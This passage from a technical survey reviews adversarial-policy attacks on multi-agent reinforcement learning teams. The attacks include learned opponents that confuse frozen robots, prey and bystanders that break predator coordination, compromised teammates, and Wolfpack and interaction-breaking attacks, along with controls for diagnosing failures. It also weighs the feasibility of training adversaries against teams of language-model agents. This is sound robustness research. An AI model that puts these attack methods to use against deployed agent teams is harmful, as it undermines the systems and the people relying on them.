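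The blocker supplied with the runner won 47% of games, while the learned adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversaries in the penalty game never stood up either.

This tactic can't work in sumo, because a player that falls first loses. The adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One of the three frozen humanoids fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than ordinary opponents did, and they did poorly in the ant contest. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a player is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what that player observes. The adversary's joint positions supply 24 of the values a player observes in the humanoid contest and 15 in the ant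 contest. But the four-legged ant is probably also harder to topple, so this comparison is weak evidence for their explanation.

### Blinding the runner

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any opponent that behaves strangely enough would make the runner fall, using one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force. Each stopped the runner in less than 1% of games. In the penalty game, however, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so strangeness alone may explain more of the adversary's success there.

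The researchers then blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the other robot's joint positions in the runner's input with constants from a typical starting position. They left the rest of the input unchanged and tested the runner against the same blockers again.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Learned adversary | 86% | 1% |

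The runner does worse when it can't see an ordinary blocker, as one would expect, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the adversary. The adversary therefore won because of how the runner reacted to what it saw, not by getting in the way or playing well in any normal sense. The test also shows that the runner could have won, because the same network with the same weights did win once the part of its input showing the adversary stopped changing.

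Blinding the runner isn't a defence. It makes the runner lose many games to ordinary blockers, and the adversary wasn't retrained against the blinded runner.

The same test is harder to interpret in a chase. A pursuer can do damage by catching agents or by changing where they go, and blinding the team removes only the second effect. In the running example, a blinded team might walk straight into the pursuer and score less, even if its reactions had caused most of the damage when it could see. A higher score would be easier to interpret. If four blinded agents visit more sites than four sighted ones against a pursuer that hovers between two sites, the sighted team's reactions must have been hurting its score.

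Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Training against both did less harm, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary, but by a different method: they lay on the ground where the runner would trip over them. The extra training had apparently protected the runner against confusing behavior but not against physical contact.

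### Prey that train against frozen predators

An adversary facing a team instead of a single robot may see only some of its opponents at any moment. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a version of simple tag, the MPE chase in which several slow predators hunt faster prey. The predators, the team under test, trained through self-play for 2.5 million steps and were then frozen while the prey learned to escape them. Both sides used DDPG or MADDPG rather than PPO. The games ranged from one prey against three predators to four prey against two. A second environment, World Communication, adds food for the prey, a forest that hides agents inside it, and a lead predator that sees everyone and can send messages to the other predators.

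Ma and colleagues limited the prey's view in three ways. In some tests, each predator disappeared from view with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In others, the prey could see predators only within a distance of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 units. In World Communication, the forest limited the prey's view. These limits made the task harder for the adversary, whereas the formal model gives the predators the full state. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a team copes when its own view is limited.

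The SUB-PLAY method trains several policies for each prey and switches between them according to how many predators the prey can see. With three predators, each prey has four policies, for zero, one, two and three visible predators. Ma and colleagues call each case a subgame. Each policy has its own replay buffer and has a narrower problem to solve than one policy for all cases would.

Some of these cases are rare, however. If each of $N$ predators is visible with probability $\mu$, a prey sees exactly $k$ of them with probability

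$$q_k=\binom{N}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{N-k}$$

With three predators and $\mu=0.75$, the four cases make up 1.6%, 14.1%, 42.2% and 42.2% of all steps, so the policy for an empty view would get hardly any training. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between buffers. A step from case $j$ also enters the buffer for case $k$ with probability

$$D_{j\to k}=\min\left\{1,\ (\lambda-q_k+\sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{n}}\right\}$$

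where $n$ is the number of subgames, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $q_k$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. (If $q_k$ exceeds $\lambda$, $\sigma$ replaces the whole bracket.) Buffers that fill slowly receive more copies, and neighbouring cases supply most of them. In the example, the empty-view buffer would receive about 80% of the steps in which the prey saw one predator and a little over half of those in which it saw three. During training, SUB-PLAY also tests each policy and keeps the best version.

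Ma and colleagues compared SUB-PLAY with three other kinds of prey. The scripted prey moves in a straight line at a fixed speed and changes direction after a collision. The self-play prey trained with its own predators and never trained against the frozen team. The third kind, which they call "victim-play", uses Gleave and colleagues' approach of training one policy against the frozen opponent. The table shows how often three MADDPG predators caught two prey.

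| Prey | Each predator hidden 25% of the time | Each predator hidden 50% of the time | Sight limited to 0.5 units | Sight limited to 2 units | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 90.0% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| Self-play | 92.0% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 70.4% |
| Victim-play | 78.2% | 72.7% | 72.8% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| SUB-PLAY | 57.9% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 48.9% |

Collisions between predators and prey fell even more steeply, from 12.6 per game with scripted prey to 3.1 with SUB-PLAY in the first column, and from 10.0 to 1.4 in the forest.

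The self-play row supports training prey against the team itself. Outside the forest, prey that had learned to escape other predators did no better against this team than prey that ran in straight lines. Prey trained against the frozen team also needed only about 20,000 steps to converge, compared with about 700,000 for the predators.

### Where SUB-PLAY falls short

SUB-PLAY had a lower catch rate than Victim-play in 96 of 100 combinations of game, algorithm and sensing limit. In the other four, the two rates differed by less than two percentage points. Three of those four combinations used MADDPG in games of three prey against three predators.

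SUB-PLAY's lead is smaller against two refinements of Victim-play. The first rewards the prey for the difference between its own reward and the predators'. The second, adapted from attacks on Go programs, trains the prey against earlier versions of the predators before training it against the final version. Both had information that SUB-PLAY lacked, since Ma and colleagues gave the first the predators' rewards and the second six saved versions of the predators. SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate of the four methods in 65% of the combinations, and the second refinement had the lowest in 22%. When two DDPG prey faced three predators, the second refinement did best in seven of the ten comparisons.

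SUB-PLAY's prey also did badly against predators they hadn't trained with. Scripted predators caught scripted prey in 23% to 30% of games, but caught SUB-PLAY's prey in 28% to 44%. Ma and colleagues explain that their prey always moved at top speed, which made collisions more likely, and had lost the ability to dodge nearby predators. An adversary can therefore badly damage one team's performance while playing worse than a simple script against another team.

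It is also doubtful how much of SUB-PLAY's lead comes from the subgames. When the prey can see every predator, only one of the policies is ever used, and Ma and colleagues note that dividing the game and sharing experience have no effect. SUB-PLAY still led in that setting. The three MADDPG predators caught two SUB-PLAY prey in 62.7% of games and two Victim-play prey in 91.4%. The only other component is a step that selects the best version during training. In a separate test of the components, subgames alone did worse than Victim-play under all five sensing limits. Testers can add the selection step to any training method. Adding it to Victim-play might have closed much of the gap, but Ma and colleagues did not test that combination.

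The way the prey escaped makes it hard to call the predators' failure a coordination failure. The prey usually fled at full speed to the edges of the map in different directions, then stayed there and tried to get around any predator that came close. Seeing the predators hardly helped the prey. In the same game, when the prey could see no predators, the predators caught them in 63.8% of games, almost the same rate as when the prey could see every predator. Prey that couldn't see the predators can't have been deliberately luring them out of position. Scattering might still expose a team that can't agree on who should chase whom, but the prey might equally be making good use of their speed. A test with a lone predator, or with predators that ignore each other, would help to separate these two explanations.

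Ma and colleagues tried several defences. The attack still worked after they retrained the predators against the prey for five rounds. Switching among several predator policies made almost no difference if the prey could train against all of them. If the prey could train against only a third of them, the attack usually weakened, by as much as 43%, but in a few settings it became up to 10% stronger.

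### Bystanders as adversaries

An adversary can be an agent other than the team's declared opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added neutral agents that take no direct part in the frozen agents' task. This method requires no access to the team, unlike the attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which targets one team member and then the teammates that respond.

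Peng and colleagues ran most of their tests in StarCraft battles, where agents with frozen policies fight units controlled by the game. The battles also include neutral units, which don't attack the agents and which moved at random while the agents were learning. The researchers then trained the neutral units with QMIX, an off-policy method that combines each agent's value estimate into one estimate for the group. They ran similar tests with cars in a driving simulator.

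| Task | Frozen agents | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 8 | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squads of ten | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 1 | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues claim that the attack lowers success from at least 95% to at most 10% in every task, but this is not true of either driving task. In StarCraft, the attack hurt lone agents about as much as teams, so these results are not evidence of coordination failures. Some of the harm may come from plain obstruction, which teamwork could not overcome.

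Neutral agents can't observe the team's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded them for damaging the team and delaying its task. A network with memory estimates this reward at each step from what the neutral agents can see, and it learns to make its estimates for a whole game add up to the final outcome. In the battle of eight marines, neutral agents trained with this reward cut the team's win rate by 80%, compared with 20% for the traditional adversarial reward, which is the negative of the team's reward. On the highway, the reductions were 90% and 25%. In a harder StarCraft battle, both rewards led to a 90% reduction. Peng and colleagues argue that the traditional reward makes learning difficult because it gives the adversary almost entirely negative feedback at the start of training. A tester who uses it and finds no weakness should therefore try a more informative reward before declaring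 the team robust.

Retraining again had a drawback. A StarCraft team trained against the neutral agents won 80% of battles under attack, up from 0%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%.

### Pursuers that crash into each other

*Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Llanes, Williams and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a coordination failure. A group of evaders must reach a goal and slow almost to a stop there, while an equal number of pursuers defend it. The pursuers can accelerate harder, so a lone evader has little chance of getting through.

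The evaders learned with MAPPO, while the pursuers followed fixed scripts rather than learned policies. One script, pure pursuit, steers towards the evader's current position. The other, augmented proportional navigation, steers in response to the rotation of the line between pursuer and evader and to the evader's acceleration. Under both scripts, a pursuer receives its own state and the movement of its assigned evader, but not its teammates' positions. Each evader receives information about every drone and about which pursuer is chasing which evader.

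Two pursuers that come within 0.2 metres of each other crash and drop out. With two drones on each side, the evaders learned to lead both pursuers into a quick collision and then fly to the goal. With four on each side, the evaders turned abruptly in small clusters and circled the pursuers until the pursuers bunched up and collided. The table shows the share of evaders that reached the goal.

| Evaders' training | Two against two, pure pursuit | Two against two, navigation rule | Four against four, pure pursuit | Four against four, navigation rule |
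|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the pursuer team | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| One evader against one pursuer | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Without pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

A cooperative evasion strategy that other researchers designed by hand reached 79% in the second column, so the learned strategy did better. The drop to 54% in the last column suggests that the attack becomes harder to organise with more drones, at least against the better of the two scripts.

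Each pursuer here could fly the same path safely if it were alone, so the crash is a coordination failure in the strict sense.

However, the designers gave the evaders a reason to look for this weakness. In the two-against-two game, the evaders earned 10 points for each pursuer that crashed and 30 for each evader that reached the goal, so crashes could supply up to 20 of the 80 available points. The weakness could also have been predicted from the scripts, which gave the pursuers no way to avoid teammates they couldn't see. The evaders learned how to exploit it. The result would be more impressive if evaders rewarded only for reaching the goal had discovered the collisions.

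Llanes and colleagues also flew the two-against-two game with four small real drones. The evaders passed the pursuers, led them into a collision and then turned back to the goal. For this flight, the pursuers counted as crashed if they came within 0.5 metres of each other, while a catch still required a pursuer to come within 0.2 metres of an evader, which made the evaders' task easier. The researchers give no success rate over repeated flights.

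Gavin and Bronz trained three pursuers alongside a learning evader, and the pursuers learned to avoid such crashes by keeping clear of each other. We don't know how well they would still do this if their policies were frozen and an evader were trained against them with a reward for each crash.

Scripted opponents are easy to exploit even in one-on-one pursuit. In *AgilePE* (2026), an evader trained through self-play faced a scripted pursuer that always tracked it directly. The evader dashed to the side and circled, and the pursuer turned too slowly to keep the evader within its detection cone.

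### Teams run by language models

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, tested whether language models can hunt as a team. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, has five grid-world tasks, including one pursuit task. A separate copy of a language model controls each agent. In the main tests, an agent sees a 5 by 5 square around itself, keeps its last five observations in memory and can broadcast a short anonymous message to nearby agents. They tested thirteen models, with five runs of each task and no task-specific training.

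Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini were among the strongest models in the pursuit task. Widening the view from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 generally improved the results, but a 7 by 7 view added little. In the pursuit task, teams of 12 did better than smaller or larger ones. Across the five tasks, the agents often crowded into one area and blocked each other, much as Stephens and Merx's grid predators did decades earlier. Some agents also formed small groups that failed to share information with the rest of the team. Messages influenced the agents' individual moves, but the agents' movements predicted the team's success better than their messages did.

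Ruan and colleagues measured how well each team hunts the prey that comes with the benchmark, and did not train that prey against the language models. This is closer to testing against a script than to a stress test. There seems to be no published pursuit experiment in which an opponent has learned to beat a team of language models. The thirteen models they tested are old by now, and newer ones may well coordinate better.

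The number of model calls required is one likely reason for the gap. A team of four needs four calls per step, so the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used to train one adversary would require 80 million calls. The 20,000 steps that SUB-PLAY's prey needed would require only 80,000. Training an off-policy adversary in a small grid world therefore looks feasible.

### The experiments side by side

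The table also includes two drone studies from the account of PPO training, for comparison.

| Study | Adversary's algorithm | Adversary's seat | Team or agent under test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | PPO | Opponent in two-player robot games | Frozen single robots | Adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, ordinary blocker in 47% |
| Ma and colleagues | DDPG or MADDPG | Prey | Frozen predator teams | Catch rate fell from about 90% to 58% with two prey and three predators |
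| Peng and colleagues | QMIX | Neutral bystanders | Frozen StarCraft units and cars | Eight marines' win rate fell from 95% to 8% |
| Llanes and colleagues | MAPPO | Evaders | Scripted pursuers that never learn | At least 94% of evaders reached the goal in two-against-two games |
| Kalanther and colleagues (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Evader | Frozen pair of learned pursuers | Pursuers' win rate fell from 80% to 3% |
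| Gavin and Bronz | Self-play | Evader | Pursuers that were still learning | Pursuers caught the evader in 88% of games |
| Ruan and colleagues | None | None | Teams of language models, with no task training | No learned opponent |

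## Adversaries that act through the team's own members

The pursuers, evaders and bystanders described so far can affect a team only by moving in the same world. A tester can also attack the team from inside, by replacing a member with an adversary or by tampering with what members see or do. In the running example, an adversarial policy could control one of the four agents, or the simulator could hide a teammate from another agent.

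### What each route can reveal

An outside pursuer leaves the team's sensors and controls intact, so any mistakes are the team's own. The pursuer can only create situations that a real opponent could also create. But it is a poor test of how much the agents depend on each other. A pursuer can remove an agent only by catching it, so a team that is good at avoiding capture may never have to cope with losing a member.

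An inside attack tests this directly. It can also exploit the agents' reliance on one another. If agents leave each site to the closest teammate, a hostile agent can wait next to a site without visiting it, and the others will stay away. A pursuer can't do this because the agents don't count it as a teammate.

An inside attack also takes away some of the team's capacity, which is a drawback because three agents may score less than four however well they coordinate. The natural comparison is therefore a team with one member switched off. If that team scores 3 and a team with a hostile member scores 1, the two-point difference comes from what the hostile agent did to its teammates. Tampering with observations can also produce impossible scenes, such as a teammate that vanishes in an open room, so the team may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

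None of the experiments below is a pursuit game, and most use StarCraft battles.

### One compromised teammate

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turns one member of a team into an adversary, which is trained by reinforcement learning while the other members' policies stay fixed. The attacker can't choose which agent it controls, change what the others observe or inspect their networks. It sees the full state while it trains in a simulator, but only its own observations afterwards. Earlier attacks on cooperative teams mostly altered the agents' observations and needed their network weights, which an outsider rarely has.

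To steer its teammates, the adversary needs a measure of its influence on them. Mutual information is an obvious candidate. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If two agents each pick left or right at random, it is zero, and if one always copies the other, it is one bit. The mutual information between the adversary's action $b_t$ and teammate $i$'s next action can be written as

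$$I(b_t;a^i_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=H(a^i_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-H(a^i_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

where $a_t$ are the teammates' current actions and $H$ is uncertainty. The trouble is that influence in either direction raises this number. An adversary that learns to step left whenever its teammate is about to step left makes the second term small and scores well, although it has changed nothing. With frozen teammates, this is also the easiest thing to learn. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term and build the adversary's objective on the first, which depends on what the teammates do.

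The adversary can strongly influence a teammate without harming the team, for example by pushing it off course to a site that nobody else was going to visit. The method therefore trains a second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", which at each step picks the action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. The adversary learns to steer its teammates towards those actions, and the two learners adapt to each other.

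Li and colleagues applied the attack to StarCraft teams, simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents, and a swarm of real robots. For the swarm, they trained the adversary in simulation and then froze it. They describe this as the first successful attack on a real robot swarm.

### Hitting the agents that respond

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts from the observation that a team can often cover for one disrupted member. Its attack disrupts one agent and then the agents that would help it. The attack overrides these agents' actions, so it needs far more access than a hostile teammate has.

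The attack relies on $Q^{tot}$, an estimate of the team's future return for each combination of actions, as learned by QMIX. It first picks an agent $i$ at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest estimate, given what the others are doing:

$$\tilde a^i_t=\arg\min_{a}\,Q^{tot}(s_t,a,a^{-i}_t)$$

It then calculates how each other agent's preferences would shift if the team made one learning update in response to that bad action. Suppose the attack makes agent 1 turn away from the north-east site. If the update would raise agent 2's preference for that site from 20% to 45%, and agent 3's from 10% to 12%, agent 2 is the better target. This is only a proxy for which agents will help, since a frozen team makes no such update during a game. The attack overrides the chosen followers for the next three steps.

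Finally, the attacker decides when to strike. A Transformer network predicts the next few states, and the attacker uses them to estimate how much value the team would lose from a four-step attack starting now or at any of the next 19 steps. It is most likely to strike when an attack starting now would do the most damage.

The experiments used six StarCraft maps, with teams of three to ten units and five random seeds per method. Attackers could attack at most 4 or 8 steps per battle. They came from separate training runs, so they were not best responses to the particular teams they faced. For comparison, the teams also faced random attacks and EGA, which combines a varied set of attackers that each target one agent at a time. The table gives average win rates over the six maps.

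| Team's training | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| EGA attacks (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL, the paired training method, continues to train the team during the Wolfpack attack. It restored almost all of the lost performance. WALL teams also performed better under random and EGA attacks than the teams trained on those attacks.

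The comparison between attacks is not entirely fair, because the budget limits how many steps are attacked, not how many agents. In the battle of eight marines against eight, one Wolfpack attack can change ten actions, one in the first step and three in each of the next three. An attacker that targets one agent at a time can change only four over the same steps. On the two maps with three units a side, Wolfpack hits a single follower, so the numbers are equal, and the results are mixed. On one of these maps, Wolfpack cut the ordinary team's win rate to 31.0%, and EGA cut it to 66.5%. On the other, Wolfpack cut it to 84.4% and EGA to 72.4%.

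A better control kept the number of followers and attacked steps the same but chose both at random. On the two maps where the researchers tried it, this did less damage than the full method, and so did attacking the agents nearest to the first target. Choosing the right agents at the right time therefore matters, though probably less than the table suggests.

### Cutting the team in two

The Wolfpack attack searches for actions that lower the team's value. The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) targets the links between agents instead. It splits the team into two groups and aims to minimise how much each group's behaviour reveals about the other's.

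One part of the attack alters the agents' observations. For each agent, it estimates the mutual information between each number the agent observes and the actions of the agents in the other group, then sets the most informative numbers to zero. In StarCraft, these numbers described the other group's units, so the attack effectively makes the two groups invisible to each other.

The other part replaces the smaller group's actions, with a fixed probability, with those that carry the least information about what the larger group is doing. In practice, this usually meant retreating. In one battle, the attack drove a medic away from the wounded units it should have been healing.

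The paired training method, IBAL, draws a new split at the start of each training game and makes the attack on actions more frequent as the team improves. Lee and colleagues used the same six maps and retrained the older methods for longer than the Wolfpack experiments had. Averaging their results over the maps gives these win rates:

| Team's training | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
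|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 97% | 72% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| EGA attacks (ROMANCE) | 98% | 83% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 98% | 85% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| Interaction-breaking attacks (IBAL) | 99% | 89% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

The new attack cut WALL's win rate from 98% to 14%. IBAL performed much better against attacks it had not trained on, but it did worse than WALL under the Wolfpack attack on four of the six maps.

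The attack in the first row hides teammates throughout the battle, whereas the Wolfpack attack changes actions in only 4 or 8 steps. On the three maps with the smallest teams, the settings of the first-row attack also imply that it replaces one unit's action at every step, which is close to removing that unit. The 6% therefore does not show that breaking interaction is the most efficient way to hurt a team.

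The last column helps separate the two effects. On four maps, switching off one random unit did about as much damage to the ordinary team as the attack did. With eight marines, for example, the team won 13% of battles with one marine disabled and 7% under attack. The attack therefore reveals little on those maps that a simple fault would not. On the other two maps, the attack did far more damage. A mixed squad of nine won 81% of battles with one unit disabled but only 19% under attack, and a squad of ten with a medic won 51% with one unit disabled and 0% under attack.

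The attack also works on teams trained with MAPPO. On three maps, it cut their win rates from about 98% to between 5% and 11%, and IBAL training raised them to at least 95%. Lee and colleagues included one defence that trains teams against a PPO attacker, ATLA. The attacker adds small amounts of noise to one agent's observations and receives the negative of the team's reward. QMIX teams trained with ATLA won an average of 11% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack.

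The test closest to the running example is a foraging game on a 20 by 20 grid. Agents that can see three squares in each direction must collect six pieces of food, some of which take several agents to collect. Under attack, the success rate fell from 97% to 56% for ten ordinary agents, but only from 96% to 95% for ten IBAL agents. IBAL was less effective with five agents, with a success rate under attack of 70%, compared with 48% for ordinary agents.

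### When the adversary just blocks the door

An adversary in a teammate's place can easily lower the score by refusing to do its job. Suppose an agent and its partner must split up to visit a northern and a southern site, both behind one door. The shared score is 1 if they go to different sites, 0 if they go to the same one, and −1 if the partner blocks the door.

| | Partner goes north | Partner goes south | Partner blocks the door |
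|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes north | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent goes south | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A partner that learns to minimise the score will block the door. The score is then −1 whatever the agent does, so the test can't distinguish a well-coordinated agent from a useless one, and training the agent against this partner won't help.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) calls this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own incentive in the underlying game. An adversarial pursuer doesn't have this problem, because hurting the team is already its goal in the game.

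Self-sabotage is common in practice. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a small kitchen from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. One existing method, adversarial diversity, tries to get agents to discover different ways to cook by rewarding them for scoring well with their own partners and badly with others. Its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, as the method rewards, but in the mixed pairs they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish.

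### An adversary that must suit some partner

Their remedy is to admit only adversaries that would be ideal teammates for somebody. Let $\pi$ be the frozen partner, $\nu$ the adversary in the other seat and $V$ the shared return. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nu\in\arg\max_{\nu'}V(\pi',\nu')\ \text{ for some partner } \pi'$$

Blocking the door is not the best reply to any partner, so the constraint rules it out. Going north is the best reply to a partner that goes south, so the constraint allows it. Against a frozen agent that always goes north, the adversary also goes north, and the score is 0. This result is useful because the agent could have guaranteed an average of 0.5 against any permitted adversary by choosing each site half the time.

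Rational Policy Gradient enforces the constraint through a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator and learns only to raise their shared score. The manipulator learns to play in a way that makes an adversary trained to cooperate with it do badly with the frozen partner.

Each round begins with a trial learning step, in which the adversary adjusts to the manipulator. The adjusted adversary then plays the frozen partner, and the algorithm calculates how the manipulator could have behaved differently to change that learning step and lower the score. It updates the manipulator accordingly, then gives the adversary a real learning step. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

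Lauffer and colleagues considered PPO but used a simpler actor-critic method because they worried that clipping might interfere with the calculation through the learning step. They also let the adversary practise a little with the frozen partner so that it doesn't fail merely because the partner is unfamiliar.

In the small kitchen, a frozen cook that scored 240 with its usual partner scored 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. The frozen cook relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary went anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, since either direction works when both cooks use it.

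The result also casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that the kitchen allows very little real diversity and that agents score badly together only if they have an incentive to sabotage. The researchers based this on the agents trained with the diversity method, which scored 240 even in mixed pairs once the rationality constraint was added. But the anticlockwise cook shows that two sensible habits can clash in the same kitchen. A more likely explanation for the high scores is that the constrained agents had learned to adapt to each other.

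A second test used a grid game in which two agents collect red or green coins and earn 1 point when they meet and match colours. The agents couldn't see each other's positions. Each row of the table shows a frozen agent trained in a different way. The last column comes from an adversary that maximises regret, the gap between what another partner could have achieved with the adversary and what the frozen agent achieved.

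| Frozen agent's training | Reward in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary, lowest score | Rational adversary, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational diversity | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational lowest-score adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational highest-regret adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

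The unrestricted adversary collected no coins and gave every agent the same score of 0. The regret adversary clearly separated fragile agents from robust ones. The lowest-score adversary should have reduced scores at least as much as the regret adversary, since both face the same constraint and only the lowest-score adversary is trained solely to minimize the score. However, it left the self-play agent's reward at 0.96, so its training must have got stuck. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to converge to a rational policy and that its gradient estimates are noisy.

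The definition also has a loophole, because a policy that is best with one partner counts as rational whatever it does in situations that never arise with that partner. For example, an adversary could work perfectly with a cook that always starts by stepping left, but block the dispenser as soon as a cook steps right. Practice with the frozen partner makes this less likely, but the constraint alone does not rule it out.

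### Is a hostile teammate realistic?

Robots that all run their owner's software have no reason to betray each other, but some systems admit outsiders. Li and colleagues mention clusters of computers that share work, which an attacker could join as an ordinary worker, and roads, where an attacker can drive their own car. They also consider hijacked agents. The other two StarCraft attacks are harder to defend as realistic threats, because somebody who can override several agents at a chosen moment could switch them off instead.

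A faulty team member can do similar damage to a hostile one. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, disabling one unit reduced the average win rate of ordinary teams from 97% to 25%. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable. With three marines a side, even the IBAL team won only 25% of battles with one disabled, so two marines may be too few. With eight a side, though, the IBAL team won 87% with one marine disabled, while the ordinary team won 13%. Seven marines can evidently win, and most of the ordinary team's failure came from how the remaining marines played. Those on the IBAL team pulled back their weakest members, put a healthier one in front and fired at one enemy at a time.

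Unfamiliar partners also cause trouble. A robot may have to work with a newer software version, another company's machine or a person. Lauffer and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs in an Overcooked layout where one cook must pass ingredients to the other. Two groups trained by ordinary self-play were completely incompatible, although they differed only in how strongly training encouraged random exploration and neither was trained to do harm. The anticlockwise cook also behaves as a well-meaning newcomer might.

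Breakdowns, however, aren't timed to do the most damage. Ordinary StarCraft teams won 79% of battles under random attacks and 39% under the Wolfpack attack, and much of that gap comes from the attacker's choice of when to strike and which agent to hit next. Disabling agents at random therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of breakdowns, and a targeted attack gives a more pessimistic one.

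## Measuring the damage and finding its cause

When a learned adversary halves a team's score, the agents may be getting in each other's way, each agent may cope badly with the adversary even when alone, or the adversary may have created a situation that no team could win. A tester can't tell which from the score alone, and has to take several measurements in each game and run extra tests that change one thing at a time.

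### What to record in each game

The capture rate is the share of games in which the pursuers catch their target or, when one pursuer hunts a team, the share of agents it catches. Time to capture is the number of steps before the catch. Task completion is how much of its job the team finishes, such as the number of sites it visits in the running example. Collisions with teammates, walls and the adversary need separate counts. The fall in return compares the learned adversary $\nu$ with an ordinary opponent $\nu_0$:

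$$V(\pi,\nu_0)-V(\pi,\nu)$$

Time to capture is easy to misread because some games end without a capture. Suppose one team of hunters catches the evader in every game, after 60 steps on average, and another catches it in half of its games, after 30 steps on average. An average over captures alone makes the second team look twice as fast. If every escape counts as 100 steps, the full length of a game, the first team averages 60 steps and the second 65.

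An adversary could cut the average score in the running example from 3.6 sites to 2 in several ways. It might catch two agents early in each game. It might also catch nobody but cause two agents to keep heading for the same site, or the whole team to spend most of its time hiding behind walls. Return falls by 1.6 in every case, so the tester also needs to record captures, duplicate visits and time spent hiding to distinguish them.

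A single measure, such as capture rate, can give a misleading picture of teamwork. Using *MatrixWorld*, a grid-world platform for pursuit games, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained 20 pursuers to surround five evaders, with four pursuers needed for each capture. The capture rate rose during training, but so did the number of collisions, even though the penalty for a collision (12 points) was larger than the reward for a capture (10 points).

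### Controls that narrow down the cause

Comparing the learned pursuer with random and scripted ones shows how much of the damage depends on learning. If a pursuer that runs at the nearest agent does as much harm as the learned one, the team has a problem that a simple opponent can expose. One script covers very little, though, so the team's worst score over a varied set of scripts is a much tougher baseline than its score against a single one. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 189 versions of a scripted enemy team, which differ in whether the enemies shoot, whom they attack, whether they stick with a target, where they move and how far away they start.

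Training several adversaries from different random seeds shows whether the weakness is easy to find. If four out of five learn to hover between the northern sites, the team probably has a consistent problem there. If only one does, the weakness may still be real but is harder to find.

The remaining controls change the team. Here are some invented results for the running example, in sites visited:

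| Test | Scripted pursuer | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| One agent alone, with one site to visit | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Agent 1 replaced | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Agent 2 replaced | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agent 3 or 4 replaced | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Whole team retrained against the adversary | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The lone agent does almost as well against the learned adversary as against the script, so individual skill is unlikely to be the main problem. The test is fairly demanding because the adversary has only one agent to pursue. But a frozen agent may also behave oddly without its usual teammates, so its score against the script is needed as a baseline.

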